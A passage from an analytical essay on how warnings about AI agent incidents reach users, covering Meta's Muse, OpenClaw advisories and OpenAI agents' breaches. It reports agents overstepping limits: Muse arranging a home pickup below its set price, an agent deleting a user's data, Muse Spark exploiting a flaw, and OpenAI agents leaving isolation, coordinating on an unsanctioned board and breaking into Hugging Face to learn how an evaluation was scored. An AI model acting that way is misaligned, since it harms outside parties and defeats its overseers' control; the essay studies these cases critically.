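Freedom of the Press Foundation repeated Aten's claim on September 30, the day Reece published his test. It qualified the claim with "reportedly", but many readers would already have been inclined to believe it. Reece thinks technical evidence from Meta won't reassure people because of the company's history of privacy violations. Distrust of Meta can therefore make a doubtful warning as believable as an accurate one.

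### The advice that followed

Arntz, who writes for the security firm Malwarebytes, gave the most practical advice. He told users to treat an agent's setup screen as a security review and to check five things: which accounts it can reach, what data it can read, what actions it can take, which it takes automatically, and who can receive what it sends. For Marketplace, he suggested meeting buyers in a public place and keeping automatic sending off if the user only wants help with drafting. Malwarebytes sells identity theft protection, but none of this advice requires buying anything.

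Either of the last two suggestions would have kept the buyer away from Robb's door, and both are quick to follow. Following the full checklist takes much more work, especially for someone who has just installed a new app and wants to see it work.

Other critics focused on the data Muse collects. Freedom of the Press Foundation noted that Meta trains its models on people's conversations with Muse by default. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, published *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. These complaints are legitimate, but a user who opted out of training would still have had an agent that could send strangers to the house.

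Robb first responded by telling Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That instruction is a weaker safeguard than changing the permission, since Muse had apparently already strayed from the minimum price he gave it.

Warnings that arrive after setup can also come too late to protect users' data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that users can withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen.

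### What Muse's users did

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He said he would consider turning it back on, and he was testing Grok Bot, a rival agent. So even the victim kept using agents, although testing new products is his job. Sood also mentions an X user who called the incident "dangerous and creepy" and said they had deleted Muse.

There is very little evidence beyond these two people. Meta doesn't appear to have published how many people removed Muse or changed its permissions after September 28. The download figures are no substitute, because they describe the period before the incident. They also differ widely, with Zetik giving 900,000 for the first week and Arntz, citing the Guardian, giving 3 million.

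Grantham-Philips wrote in October that downloads had "skyrocketed" since the launch, but a running total of downloads can't fall. Suppose 3 million people had downloaded the app, 5% of them deleted it because of Robb's story, and another million installed it in the following month. The total would rise to 4 million despite the 150,000 deletions. It also wouldn't show how many people kept Muse but turned off automatic replies, as Arntz recommended.

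Meta could answer the question from its own records by comparing the share of Marketplace sellers who chose "always allow" before and after the story broke. It could also show the clearer prompt to only a random half of new users at first, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

Companies' responses are easier to document. On October 2, Apple announced new Mac controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history, without naming any agent. That month, researchers at the security firm Claroc found they could open private material through more than 6,800 links that Muse had created for sharing conversations. Wilkins (2026) explained in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that once somebody opened such a link, its full address could end up in a searchable database. Some of the conversations contained bank transactions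 and loan applications. Meta said it had switched off the sharing feature, which stopped new leaks of this kind whether or not users had read a warning.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025, and it became popular in late January 2026. It can read files and run commands, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which anyone can write.

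The first warning about OpenClaw came from its own documentation, which told users that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. China's industry ministry issued an alert on February 5. A week later, the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use OpenClaw on computers that hold sensitive or confidential data. In March, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, issued an advisory describing the risks of hidden instructions in web pages, malicious skills, software flaws, and the agent misunderstanding a request and deleting something important.

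CNCERT's recommendations included keeping OpenClaw's management port off the public internet, running the agent in an isolated container and not storing passwords or keys as plain text. A system administrator would know how to follow this advice, but by then OpenClaw was reaching people who couldn't install it unaided. In early March, hundreds of people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen so that engineers could set it up for them. Someone who needs an engineer to install a program probably can't move it into a container afterwards. The Dutch advice was easier to understand, though following it might mean using a second computer.

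People in China also received conflicting signals from officials. State-run companies and government agencies told staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers, while a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on it. A resident could reasonably have concluded that the government supported OpenClaw.

The growth in OpenClaw's GitHub stars shows at most that the February warnings didn't stop interest from growing, though it is the usual evidence that people ignored the warnings. Over 100,000 users had starred the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, by the end of January, and over 200,000 by early March. A star is a kind of bookmark that takes one click to add, and few people remove it when they lose interest. Most of the growth also came before CNCERT's advisory, so it can't show how people responded to that.

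Scans of the internet come closer to measuring behaviour. On January 31, the scanning company Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed online, the condition CNCERT later warned about. Repeating the scan after March would be a fair test of the advice if researchers also knew how many copies were running in total. Otherwise, the number of exposed copies could rise because there were more users, even if a larger share of them had followed the advice.

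Some users may have had second thoughts. In March, people in China who had been charging to install OpenClaw began advertising that they would remove it for a fee. The sellers evidently hoped for customers, but their advertisements don't show how many people paid, and customers might have been put off by the running costs rather than the warnings.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her data after she gave it access to her email. Axios reports that her post went viral. Redmiles and colleagues found that people dismiss stories about victims they consider less competent than themselves. It is hard to see Yue that way, since she works in the field. It is unknown whether her readers restricted their own agents.

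### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government heard about it only in September, at least two months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Patients had no reason to take precautions in the meantime. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

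In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

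This is much better evidence than a screenshot, because outsiders with technical knowledge examined what the agents had done. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". But it is hard to see how an ordinary user should act on it. The agents weren't sorting users' mail, and no approval prompt in ChatGPT would have stopped them. People whose records were in the Medicare portal may never have used an OpenAI product.

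Cancelling a subscription would be more a protest than a precaution, and switching to a competitor wouldn't avoid the problem. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company during testing, after a contractor's mistake gave it access to the internet. In its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Meta compared the case to earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

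A few people could act on the news. A developer with a Hugging Face account could replace passwords and access keys, and an Australian who received notice of a breach could watch for fraud. For everyone else, the news was at most another reason to limit an agent's access, and Dana would have to infer that from a story about a server she has never heard of.

News of this kind is more useful to governments. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state still has to prove that. If it succeeds, the company may have to change how it tests agents, which would benefit its customers whether or not they had followed the case.

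As with Muse, no published figures isolate the effect on users. Usage totals for OpenAI's products would be hard to interpret anyway, because the company launched Dots between the break-in and the lawsuit. A poll could at least show how many people had heard of either incident and whether they thought it involved the assistant on their own phone.

### Comparing the three

| | Muse | OpenClaw | OpenAI's agents |
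|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A buyer at a named man's building | Mostly possible harms, plus a few users' accounts | Breaches of two organisations' systems |
| Main early warning | The user's own posts | Documentation, then government advisories | An outside investigation of one breach; late notice of the other |
| How soon | Within days of the sale | Within weeks of the agent becoming popular | About a month for the investigation, at least two for the notice |
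| Advice to users | Check automatic permissions, meet in public | Isolate the agent, close outside access, avoid unknown skills | Little that most people could use |
| Evidence of changed behaviour | Two individuals | Advertisements for removal; no reliable count | None published |

Robb's story is the easiest of the three to retell because it needs no technical terms and the consequence is easy to imagine. It is also the easiest to distort, since the permission that caused the problem is dull and easily left out. CNCERT's advisory, by contrast, gave plenty of instructions but included nobody a reader could identify with. Rader and Wash found a similar difference when they compared stories with advice pages. The OpenAI incidents were the most serious of the three, but individuals could do the least in response to them.

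These cases can't show that a personal story persuades best, because they involved different products and audiences, and the personal story also came with the simplest remedy. Two people are known to have cut back on Muse, but an unknown number quietly uninstalled OpenClaw, so the two known cases aren't stronger evidence of persuasion.

The best-documented changes came from organisations. Meta closed the leaking links and, by Robb's account, promised a clearer prompt. Apple announced new controls, and Chinese state bodies kept OpenClaw off office computers. Changes like these would be the best documented even if the warnings had worked on many users, because organisations announce what they change, while a person who turns off a permission usually tells nobody.
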